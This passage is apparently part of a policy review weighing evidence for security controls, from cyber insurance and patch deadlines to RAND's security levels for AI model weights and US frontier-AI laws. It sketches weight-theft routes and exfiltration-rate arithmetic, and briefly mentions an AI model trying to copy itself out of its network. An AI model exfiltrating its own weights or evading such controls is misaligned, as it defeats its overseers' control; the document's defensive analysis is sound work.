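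The early rise in accidents may mean that staff were struggling with new systems, or that hospitals had become better at noticing mistakes. Either way, the study is evidence that attestation is more than paperwork. It also suggests that the benefit of a one-off declaration can stop growing once a hospital has made it, which is a reason to check repeatedly.

*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) examines the difference between formal and actual adoption more directly. It covers more than 5,000 hospitals, which had 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. Security technology did not reduce breaches by itself, and it was less effective at hospitals classed as symbolic adopters, meaning those that adopt a practice for appearance without making it part of their work.

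However, the researchers inferred the two classes from a statistical model and from characteristics such as size, age and for-profit status, without visiting hospitals to see how they used their technology. A small hospital in the symbolic class may have wanted its technology to work but lacked the staff to run it. Stricter audits would help with a hospital that is pretending, but one that is short of staff needs money or outside help.

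### Insurers as private regulators

Insurers can make controls compulsory without a law by refusing cover to firms that lack them. Insurers tightened their requirements as ransomware losses grew after 2019. When Marsh published the questionnaire study in 2023, a Marsh executive described all the key controls in the study as "commonly required by underwriters to obtain cyber insurance".

But insurers seldom check small clients closely, because the premium doesn't justify the cost of an inspection. *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?* (Adriko and Nurse, 2024) notes that many insurers rely mainly on application forms. It compares 68 forms with three security standards, including Cyber Essentials, and finds that the forms neglected governance, incident response and recovery. It also summarises an earlier study of 24 forms, which found that insurers emphasised malware defences,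 backups and encryption over secure configuration. Secure configuration is a large part of hardening, which later ranked first in Marsh McLennan's data, so insurers did not always ask most about the controls that best predicted claims.

Competition can also weaken private regulation. Adriko and Nurse describe research that found a "race to the bottom", in which insurers compete for customers on price instead of improving those customers' security. Other researchers they cite worry that strict requirements leave many businesses without cover. An insurer's requirements don't bind a business that goes uninsured, but a government mandate would.

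Adoption of security controls has risen in Marsh McLennan's data. Risk & Insurance reports that between 2023 and 2025 the share of organisations with EDR rose from 82% to 91%, the share with target times for patching critical flaws rose from 53% to 89%, and the share that test email attachments in isolation rose from 75% to 83%. Insurers' demands are a plausible cause, but so are falling prices, publicity about ransomware and customers' requirements. Firms that could not meet insurers' demands may also have stopped applying for insurance and so dropped out of the data.

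The jump in patching targets is the least certain of these changes. The 2023 question was about a seven-day target. If the later figure includes longer targets, part of the increase comes from a looser definition. Setting a target also costs nothing, and it is an easy answer to give an insurer.

Claims have not consistently fallen as adoption of controls has risen. Marsh's clients in the United States and Canada reported 29% fewer cyber claims in 2025 than in 2024 (Lerner, 2026, *Cyber claims frequency falls 29% in US, Canada in 2025*), which Marsh attributed partly to better controls. But claims became slightly more frequent at Coalition that year, and ransomware claims at At-Bay were more frequent than in 2023. In Britain, claims fell by 20% between 2023 and 2024 but remained about a third higher than in the three preceding years (Insurance Times, *Cyber insurance claims down 20% year-on-year*).

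The controls could have worked exactly as well as Marsh McLennan's ratios suggest without leaving a visible mark on these totals. If its signal strength of 2.23 for EDR were entirely causal, raising adoption from 82% to 91% would reduce incidents by about 9%:

1 − (0.91 + 0.09 × 2.23) / (0.82 + 0.18 × 2.23) ≈ 0.09

The same calculation for patching targets, with a signal strength of 1.57, gives about 16%. Even if the two benefits did not overlap, incidents would fall by only 24%, and a 31% increase in attacks would cancel that out. Claims change by that much from year to year for other reasons, such as Akira's campaign against SonicWall devices. So neither a rise in claims nor Marsh's 29% fall shows whether insurers' requirements worked.

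### Patch deadlines and lists of exploited flaws

The simplest patching law would require firms to fix every flaw within a fixed number of days. Woods and Seymour object that this would waste much work on flaws that attackers never use. Older research put the share of flaws that attackers exploit at 5%, and the security firm VulnCheck puts it near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because newer flaws have had less time to attract attackers, but both imply that most of the patching done to meet a deadline would prevent no attacks. The number of new flaws has also grown, with more than 100,000 recorded by mid-November 2026.

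Limiting the deadline to severe flaws helps less than it seems to, because the usual severity scores poorly predict which flaws attackers will use. The American cybersecurity agency CISA instead bases deadlines on whether attackers have already used a flaw. It has listed such flaws in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue since November 2021, when it also issued a directive ordering federal civilian agencies to fix them, by default within two weeks for recent flaws and six months for older ones.

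Suppose an organisation has 1,000 unpatched flaws, attackers will eventually exploit 50 of them, and its staff can fix 200 a month. If they work in random order, they will fix about ten of those 50 in the first month. If a catalogue lists 40 of the 50, they can fix those 40 first and then about two more by chance, which is about four times as many for the same amount of work.

The catalogue's weakness is that it lists a flaw only after someone has been attacked through it. It is therefore most useful against criminals who reuse a technique on thousands of victims, and least useful to an organisation that a capable attacker might choose as its first target. A two-week deadline may also be too long if other attackers start using a flaw within days. One answer is to set a short deadline for listed flaws and a longer one for all flaws on internet-facing systems.

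Woods and Seymour present the catalogue and two older American programmes as a model for policy, and suggest that such support may partly explain why patching ranks so high in their review. The dates don't support this explanation for the catalogue, which began in November 2021. Bitsight's study with Marsh McLennan covered incidents up to June 2021, and Marsh McLennan's questionnaire study covered incidents up to that November, so patching had become a good predictor of claims without the catalogue. The older programmes, which list flaws and help software makers respond to them, could have contributed, but a strong link between patching and claims doesn't show what made firms patch.

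Evidence on compliance is more encouraging, though incomplete. Bitsight reported in 2024 that federal agencies met the catalogue's deadlines more often than organisations the directive does not bind, although organisations in general missed most of them. But agencies may have patched faster than private firms even before the directive. A fairer test would measure how much sooner agencies fix listed flaws than unlisted ones, and subtract the same difference for private firms. This would remove any general advantage agencies have, and also the effect of publicity about listed flaws if it affects both groups equally. The test would still measure only patching, so researchers would need incident records for the same agencies to find out whether the deadlines prevented break-ins.

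## Expert threat models for protecting model weights

A catalogue of exploited flaws can't help the first victim of a new technique. A developer of the most capable AI models could easily be that victim, because foreign intelligence agencies have reason to want its weights and may save a new technique for such a valuable target. None of the insurers' studies reports a theft of weights, so they can't show what would prevent one. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) instead asked experts what such attackers could do and what would stop them. Company policies and some legal texts now use the five security levels that RAND proposed.

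### From attackers to security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security, and four more were former employees of such companies. Six were government specialists in national security, six came from the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats.

RAND began by defining five classes of attacker by operational capacity (OC), meaning the people, time and money behind a single operation:

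| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, insiders | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state groups on standard operations | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

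OC3 insiders have much less money and skill than a syndicate, but they already have access. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

RAND then listed 38 attack vectors, methods that could help an attacker reach and copy weights. They range from exploiting unpatched software to seizing a data centre by military force. A method qualified if RAND found a real case in which it had worked. A method with no public case could still qualify if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several said it had happened in secret.

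The cases RAND cites vary in how much they prove. An intruder got into LastPass, a password manager, through a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a fix came out. Someone might attack an AI developer in a similar way. For armed break-ins, RAND cites a raid on a Chicago data centre, but those thieves took server equipment, not data. Even a close match shows only that a method can work, not how often it does, because nobody knows how many similar attempts failed.

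RAND next asked the experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method, on a scale from 1 (up to a 20% chance) to 5 (more than 80%). Bribing an employee scored 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Planting a job candidate scored 1 for OC1 to OC3, 3 for OC4, and 5 for OC5.

Each security level should stop the matching class of attacker, so SL3 should stop OC3. RAND generally assigned a defence to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it counters. Defences against bribery therefore begin at SL3, and defences against planted employees at SL4. RAND then revised the lists with the experts, without a formula, to allow for interactions between measures and the need for several layers of defence.

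### What the scores leave out

An attack with a score of 1 can still pose a significant risk. If an operation has a 15% chance of success and ten groups try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 80% (1 − 0.85¹⁰). RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the risk, but its scores cover one attempt at a time.

A more serious gap is that RAND's scores describe attacks on an average technology company with only SL1 protections, and RAND did not publish scores for a company with the recommended measures. The score of 4 for bribery means a 60% to 80% chance of success, but RAND's figures don't show whether an insider programme would reduce that to, say, 50% or 5%. RAND's description of SL3 as likely to thwart crime syndicates and insiders is an overall judgement, not the result of a calculation.

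RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than true averages, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. After the first round, RAND showed them tentative scores and encouraged them to concentrate on those they thought were wrong. This uses the experts' time well, but people tend to stay close to a number they have already seen, and an expert who skips a question looks the same as one who agrees.

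A single score can also obscure disagreement among experts. Expert opinions on the difficulty of model extraction (inferring a model's weights from its answers) ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

### The main measures and the evidence for them

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table lists the main measures that RAND adds at SL2, SL3 and SL4.

| Level | Measure | Evidence from the field |
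|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Hardware keys for access to weights | Login records, with few cases for hardware keys |
| SL2 | Updates within 7 days on staff devices and 21 days on production systems | Scans and questionnaires matched with claims |
| SL2 | Weights only on servers, encrypted | Incidents involving stray copies, with no comparison group |
| SL3 | Central storage and few, narrow ways to reach the weights | Indirect, from studies of exposed machines |
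| SL3 | Insider programme | Case files of convicted offenders, with no comparison group |
| SL3 and SL4 | Limits on outgoing data | None; the case rests on arithmetic |
| SL4 | Physically separate storage | Incidents in which attackers crossed the gap |
| SL4 | Confidential computing | None; the case rests on engineering |

Evidence from ordinary firms is most useful for SL2, where it supports much of the list but casts doubt on some items. RAND allows staff to reach weights remotely through a VPN, although VPNs were the main way in for ransomware at At-Bay's clients. RAND notes that attackers exploit VPN flaws within days of a fix, so a 21-day patching deadline would be too long for those devices. SL2 also includes phishing drills, which barely changed behaviour in randomised trials, and suggests changing passwords every several months, which NIST no longer recommends.

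SL2 doesn't cover insiders, which RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. SL3 does, so it limits what even authorised staff can do with the weights. They may use reviewed functions that, for example, accept and return text. They may also run their own code on a server that restricts how much data comes out, or work freely in a room with no network connection and no storage devices going in or out. RAND suggests limits of 100 people for the restricted server, 50 for the isolated room and 20 for making copies. It admits that popular tools for debugging and for studying a model's internal workings fit none of these arrangements, because they read the weights directly.

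The insider programme includes background checks on all employees, and screening every six months for those with access to weights. RAND cites an American defence department study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That doesn't show that such behaviour identifies thieves. Suppose 10 of 10,000 employees are thieves, and four of them behave in worrying ways. If 2% of honest employees do too, the programme would flag about 200 honest people along with the four thieves.

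SL4 adds confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside protected hardware that runs only approved code. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important, but in mid-2024 RAND judged that it was not yet ready for production. Nearly two years later, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still identified gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on a separate processor to isolate memory and verify code, and chip makers' threat models excluded physical attacks. A law requiring confidential computing to RAND's specification would therefore require more than those chips could provide.

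Physical separation has a longer but mixed record. RAND cites 17 families of malware that used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years, all probably the work of states. One expert told RAND that unintended connections happened about 300 times a year on classified networks that test for them. Separation still makes theft harder, but these figures don't show by how much, because nobody has published how many isolated networks there are or how many attacks on them failed.

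### Limits on outgoing data

The engineering argument is strongest for limits on outgoing data, because they slow a thief no matter how they got in. The minimum time for a theft is the size of the stolen file divided by the permitted rate. For the restricted server at SL3, RAND suggests limiting total outgoing data to less than 1% of the weights' size per year.

How long it takes to steal weights under a monthly transfer limit depends on how far the thief can compress them and how many accounts the thief controls. In RAND's example, each approved researcher could take out 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need 83 years to take 1 terabyte of weights. But RAND warns that a thief could store each weight in 4 bits and still have a model that works well. If the original used 16 bits per weight, the compressed copy would be 250 gigabytes.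 One researcher could remove that in 21 years, and an intruder with all 50 accounts could remove it in five months.

The 50 quotas add up to 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of the weights. To stay within RAND's limit of 1%, each researcher could take out only about 17 megabytes a month. A regulator would need to set the limit for all accounts together and base it on the smallest useful copy of the weights.

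At SL4 the limit covers every continuous connection and depends on hardware, such as cables that can't carry more data. RAND suggests a limit of 5% of the weights' size per year. The limit works only if no copy of the weights exists elsewhere, and RAND notes that forgotten copies and backups are often less secure than the original. Backups reduce the cost of ransomware, but each backup of the weights gives attackers another copy to steal.

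Some experts thought these limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The arithmetic supports the view that the limits are effective, provided they cover every route out, but it doesn't show how much research they would prevent.

### Layers of defence

RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. RAND says stronger attackers call for more layers because they have more unknown flaws to exploit, but it gives no calculation for these numbers.

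If each security layer fails to stop 20% of attacks and the failures are independent, two layers let through 4% of attacks and four let through 0.16%. But if 5% of attacks exploit a weakness common to all layers, such as an administrator who manages them all, four layers let through about 5.2%. Adding four more would hardly help, so finding out whether the layers share a weakness matters more than counting them.

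### Who was asked

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. At the higher levels, some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also agreed more about which measures to include than about which ones contribute most to security, which is what a rule-maker with a limited budget most needs to know.

More than half the experts were current or former staff of frontier AI companies, which would have to pay for the measures. That could lead them to play down expensive ones, although security staff may also welcome a reason for a bigger budget. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the report, is chief executive of the AI security firm Irregular, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. None of this shows that the levels are wrong, but RAND can't cite loss data to counter a suspicion of bias.

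A later RAND study shows how much the choice of experts can matter. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied the framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. They consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco and ten remotely. Those with a background in traditional cybersecurity questioned whether advanced physical protections, such as shielded rooms, were necessary or worth the cost, but most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential for defending against states.

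Suppose cybersecurity specialists score a physical attack 1 and intelligence specialists score it 4. With three intelligence specialists on a panel of 20, the average is 1.45, which rounds to 1, so the level would include no defence against that attack. With ten, the average is 2.5, and the level would include one. Intelligence specialists may know of cases that justify their view, or they may overestimate a threat they have spent their careers on. Outsiders can't tell which, because any such cases would be secret.

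### Ideas that fit in a conversation

An algorithmic insight can be a training method that someone could explain in half an hour, so limiting outgoing data offers little protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. Their five security levels range from ordinary security practice to on-site living quarters, travel restrictions and a ban on remote work.

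They identify 44 attack vectors, six of them new, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder and coaxing information out of staff. The other 38 supposedly come from the 2024 report, but the two lists don't fully match. For example, the newer list drops password guessing and adds seduction and leaks through AI coding assistants. The number of vectors depends partly on how analysts divide them up, so a longer list doesn't necessarily mean greater danger.

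The 2026 study asked experts how well defences would work, which the 2024 scores did not cover. Experts answered yes or no to whether each attack was feasible and whether defenders could mitigate it. The researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale and looked for levels where the defences seemed too weak or too strong. But adding up yes-or-no answers measures agreement among experts, not probability. If all 20 experts thought an attack had a 60% chance of success, they might all call it feasible, giving it the top score.

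Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their framework as "descriptive rather than prescriptive". It sets out what an organisation would probably need to protect a given insight from a given attacker, but does not assess whether the protection is worth the cost. RAND similarly said in 2024 that its benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A legislator who wanted to require a security level by law would still have to judge whether its benefits justify its costs.

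### Turning SL5 into a standard

RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. Parts of its benchmark were also too rough to serve as rules. For example, one requirement was a tamper-proof enclosure that meets level 6 of FIPS 140-3, but that American standard for cryptographic equipment has only four levels.

Thiergart and colleagues, working with the SL5 Task Force, have begun to write more exact requirements. The Task Force is a non-profit that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The first draft of these requirements concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. Developers would build models on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, the weights would sit in even more isolated "weight enclaves", where only tested and signed code can run. Physical limits on bandwidth should keep the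 weights from leaving even if other defences fail.

Isolation on this scale would change how developers work. Each enclave has to fit inside one facility, and any transfer above the bandwidth limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training a model across several sites might become infeasible. They are also unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and say that nobody can yet reliably detect data designed to sabotage a model. The draft covers only development and internal use, not the harder problem of serving millions of customers from an isolated network. For that problem, RAND proposed specialised hardware that could run a model but never release its weights, though it knew of no existing version.

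The draft also covers attacks that RAND left out because they don't involve stealing weights, such as poisoning training data. It mentions that an AI model might try to copy itself out of the network, but leaves specific defences for later versions.

The draft is not an independent check on RAND's levels. It adopts RAND's definition of the attacker, and its acknowledgements include at least three security experts whom RAND also thanked in 2024: Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud. Agreement between the two documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be, as with the studies that shared Marsh McLennan's claims data.

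### How far to trust the experts

The best argument for RAND's approach is that a determined attacker looks for the weakest point. Suppose a state has a 60% chance of stealing weights by bribing someone, 40% through a software flaw and 30% through a supplier. If it can try only one route, it will choose bribery. Reducing the software risk from 40% to 5% doesn't lower the chance of theft until the developer also deals with bribery. A comparison of firms with and without the software measure would show no benefit, even though the measure is necessary.

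That is why RAND recommends bundles of measures and warns that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. Claims data also omit attacks that victims never discover, and several national security experts told RAND that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. But the same reasoning makes it hard to remove anything from a bundle. If a security level has dozens of measures and no incident data, an expensive measure that does nothing can stay on the list indefinitely.

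The lower levels allow a rough check of the experts' judgement. The experts included hardware keys and fast patching, which the available field evidence supports, but also phishing drills and regular password changes, which it does not. In the survey by Axon and colleagues, other practitioners showed little ability to tell strong controls from weak ones. Defenders at SL1 and SL2 at least see attacks often enough to learn from their mistakes, while few at SL4 and SL5 ever find out whether they were right.

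The experts' estimates can also go out of date. RAND defines attackers by people, time and money, and AI agents are changing what a small team can do with a given budget. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted RAND's 2024 definitions unchanged. If OC3 attackers can now carry out attacks that once required a state, some SL4 defences belong at SL3.

AI developers could test some of the estimates through red-teaming, in which hired specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. RAND already recommends red-teaming from SL3 upwards, with the testers given access to the system's code and to employee credentials. Experts could write down their predictions before each exercise. If they gave 20 attacks a score of 4, between 12 and 16 should succeed, and only six successes would mean that they had overrated the attackers.

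Repeating the attacks with a new measure added would give a first estimate of its effect. If 12 of 20 attacks succeeded without the measure and 3 of 20 succeeded with it, the estimated reduction in the success rate would be 75%, with a 95% interval from about 25% to 92%. These tests would be more informative about SL2 and SL3 than about the levels meant to stop states, because a red team can't spend ten years placing an agent inside a company.

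## What AI laws and commitments require for model weights

Lawmakers have mostly left developers to choose their own security measures. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks for frontier AI (the most capable models) up to June 2026. Eight call for measures to protect models and their weights. The exception is a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators, and CSIS finds the omission surprising.

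These documents agree that developers should protect weights, but most say little about how well. Three American states have passed laws, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would add a federal one, and six companies have signed an accord with the White House:

| Instrument | Status | Security of weights | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Developer describes its own measures | Optional |
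| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Developer describes its own measures | Optional |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Signed July 2026; main duties start January 2028 | Developer describes its own measures | Yearly audit |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | Developer describes its own measures, subject to federal minimums | Yearly audit, plus reviews of adequacy at the largest developers |
| White House Accord | Signed September 2026; voluntary | None reported | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 |

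### Duties to describe one's own security

The California, New York and Illinois laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, according to the law firm Crowell's summary, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). In Illinois, developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure their models against cyberattack. According to CSIS, the California and New York laws require developers to disclose basic precautions against catastrophic harm.

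The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer's framework to cover "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". A large developer is one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years. The clause doesn't specify which controls to use or which kinds of attacker to defend against. Because it covers only "nonpublic" weights, it excludes those a developer releases publicly.

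A developer would also have to follow its published framework, and each day of a violation could cost it up to $1 million. This makes its promises binding, but also gives it a reason to promise little. Suppose developer A promises a hardware key for every account that can reach its weights, but has issued keys for only 98% of them. Developer B promises only passwords and text-message codes, and keeps that promise. A compliance audit would find a shortfall only at A, although A's weights are probably harder to steal.

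Federal minimums could limit this problem. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to set minimum requirements for the frameworks and review them at least once a year. Those requirements could include hardware keys or patch deadlines, but the Under Secretary would then have to decide which controls work, because the bill doesn't specify that.

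The clause on weights cites no evidence. The bill instead directs developers to build "widely-accepted" practices into their frameworks, and Illinois has a similar rule. CSIS observes that the state bills that became law were the more modest ones, which mirrored what companies already did. Companies have also adapted to the laws. Crowell reports that on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to match the three states' requirements. If lawmakers and companies copy each other, a practice can become widely accepted, as regular password changes once were, without anyone having tested it.

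### Duties to protect weights adequately

The FRONTIER Act would also require developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their precautions are adequate. The organization would report at least every six months and recommend any corrections needed.

Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers risks from storing a model, so it could include an attack using stolen weights.

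This test is a poor way to choose particular controls. Suppose a model brings $20 billion of benefits a year, and the expected loss from theft of its weights is $2 billion. A $10 million control that halved that loss would save $1 billion, a hundred times its price. But the model passes the test without the control, so the verifier would have no duty to recommend it. The verifier would also struggle to estimate the expected loss, because nobody has published the chance of theft at a company that already has RAND's recommended measures.

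*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have considered a duty of care for AI companies, along with a power to block unsafe models. A duty of care generally requires reasonable precautions. In theory, courts compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In practice, they tend to compare a company's conduct with the best practices of its industry, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). If every developer protected its weights badly, each could argue that it had met the standard.

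### Named measures and attackers

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's own frameworks are more specific, naming particular measures or the attackers those measures should stop.

As with mandates for ordinary firms, a named measure is easier to check than an outcome. RAND's SL3, for example, aims to stop crime syndicates. That target becomes more demanding as criminals improve, but it is hard to show that a developer has met it. If a red team tries to steal the weights five times and fails each time, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 45%, because a team with that chance would fail five times in a row about 5% of the time. After 20 failures in a row, the chance could still be as high as about 14%.

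Companies can also rewrite their own frameworks. CSIS suggests that they prefer flexible commitments because each company can then decide what suits its structure and products. The FRONTIER Act would still let developers change their frameworks, but they would have to publish a justification for any significant change within 30 days.

### The White House Accord and Congress

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six AI companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company, now part of SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee. As Mascellino describes them, none of these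 layers specifically addresses theft of model weights.

The companies have committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The White House said these controls should keep models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Such controls might stop a model from copying its own weights to another network, but they would do little against a bribed employee. The pledges remain voluntary and include no date for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

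Binding federal rules have progressed slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Mark Warner tried to pass a bill that would require safety testing before developers release new models (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*), but a Republican objection blocked it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Testing before release would not in itself protect weights, which a thief can take during training.

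Federal legislation could also remove state requirements before they produce any data. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Senate draft would override state AI laws. If Congress passed such a law before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin.

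### What the incident reports would contain

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups complained in a letter to the Senate's leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether AI companies were keeping "their own commitments to security and safety" (ARI, 2026). Incident reports and audits could provide some of this information.

The FRONTIER Act counts unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not the intruder copies them. The developer would have to report it within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. Illinois has the same deadline and also covers unauthorised access to weights. CSIS reports that New York allows 72 hours too, while deadlines in California and under the EU code depend on how severe the incident is.

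A report under the FRONTIER Act would have to give the date of the incident, why it counts as critical, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The bill doesn't specifically require the report to say how the intruder got in, which controls were in place, or how the developer noticed the intrusion. The Under Secretary could add those requirements by regulation. Without them, the reports would be of little use for comparing controls.

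As with insurers' figures on VPNs, researchers would also need to know how common each control is. Auditors could collect this information during the yearly audits, since they would have access to the developer's systems and records. But the bill calls for an assessment of internal controls, not counts comparable across companies.

Better monitoring could also produce more reports, as it may have done in the Israeli survey, because a developer with poor logs may never learn enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. A developer that hid a known incident for a year could face up to $365 million in penalties, but the reporting clause has no penalty for failing to monitor for incidents. Regulators would need to set minimum standards for logging before they could treat a low number of reported incidents as a good sign.

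### Who would see the data, and what a study could show

Few people outside government would see the incident reports. The FRONTIER Act would limit access to officials who need the information, though state attorneys general could also request the reports. From 2028, Congress would get an anonymised yearly summary that left out anything that might compromise a developer's cybersecurity. Because there are so few developers, the summary might show little more than the number of incidents.

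Under the bill, developers would have to publish a summary of each audit and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. They could remove details to protect their cybersecurity, and those details would probably include the information that researchers need most. The bill is unclear about whether the Under Secretary would see the full report, because one clause provides for an unredacted copy and another for a redacted one. In Illinois, developers will publish a high-level summary and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general on request.

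There is good reason for this secrecy, because a list of the controls a developer lacks would help a thief. But officials could analyse the full records and publish only the results, or let vetted researchers do so. The FRONTIER Act would make developers keep unredacted audit reports while they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so the records would still exist for later study.

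In June 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft would direct the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to audit the security measures that protect model weights. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act is a stand-alone bill drawn from that broader package.

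A single federal auditor could ask every developer the same questions and count the answers the same way. One round of audits couldn't show which controls prevent theft, but if the auditor began before new rules took effect, it could repeat the audits later and measure how much security had changed. It would still have trouble attributing the change to the rules, because nearly every comparable developer would be subject to them.

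Even complete data would include very few thefts. Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance of a theft per year, so that the industry has one every two years on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a control that halves the risk, a study would need about 900 developer-years with the control and 900 without it. If five developers had the control and five did not, the study would take 180 years.

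Crowell cites a forecast that about 30 models will exceed the 10²⁶ threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many will belong to the same few companies, and one intrusion could expose several models at once, so the number of independent cases is growing more slowly than the number of models.

A study of more common events would be more practical. Suppose 20% of accounts with access to weights trigger an alert each year because someone tries to copy data to an unapproved place. If a new restriction halved that rate, a randomised trial would need only about 200 accounts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Since RAND suggests letting at most 100 people use the restricted servers at SL3, about four developers would have to pool their results. The trial would show whether the restriction changes staff behaviour, but not whether it stops a spy.

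### Letting insurers choose the controls

Legislators could instead require developers to carry insurance and let insurers decide which controls to demand. Trout, who works at an AI insurance company, argues that this could reduce catastrophic risks from frontier AI if the government designs the requirement carefully. His employer did not fund the research.

Insurance can make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for its mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers counter it by inspecting clients, charging risky ones more and refusing those that won't take precautions. Trout asks when these efforts do more good than the moral hazard does harm. He cites studies in which pollution insurance sometimes made frequent, small releases worse, but seemed to reduce catastrophic ones such as leaks from storage tanks.

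The best reason to require insurance is that a developer may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose stolen weights could cause $20 billion of damage, and a control costing $10 million a year would cut the yearly chance of this from 1% to 0.5%. The control would save the public $100 million a year on average. A developer with only $1 billion to lose would save $5 million a year, so it wouldn't buy the control. If the developer also had to carry $2 billion of insurance, the control would save its insurer another $10 million a year. If the insurer passed this on through a lower premium, the developer would save $15 million a year in total, which is more than the control costs.

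This works only if the insurer knows roughly how effective the control is. Even then, the developer wouldn't buy a $30 million control, although the public would gain more than three times that amount from it.

Trout would limit the insurance mandate to a few leading developers and a few named catastrophic risks, and would require at least $2 billion of cover. He would bar developers from using captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because the largest firms would then be insuring themselves. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million. For policies below a few hundred million dollars, they might charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance.

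Developers could instead form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they didn't, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly. One precedent for a specialised insurer is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases premiums partly on what it finds. A single AI insurer could likewise demand expensive precautions without losing clients to a more lenient competitor, which would avoid the "race to the bottom" that researchers have described in cyber insurance.

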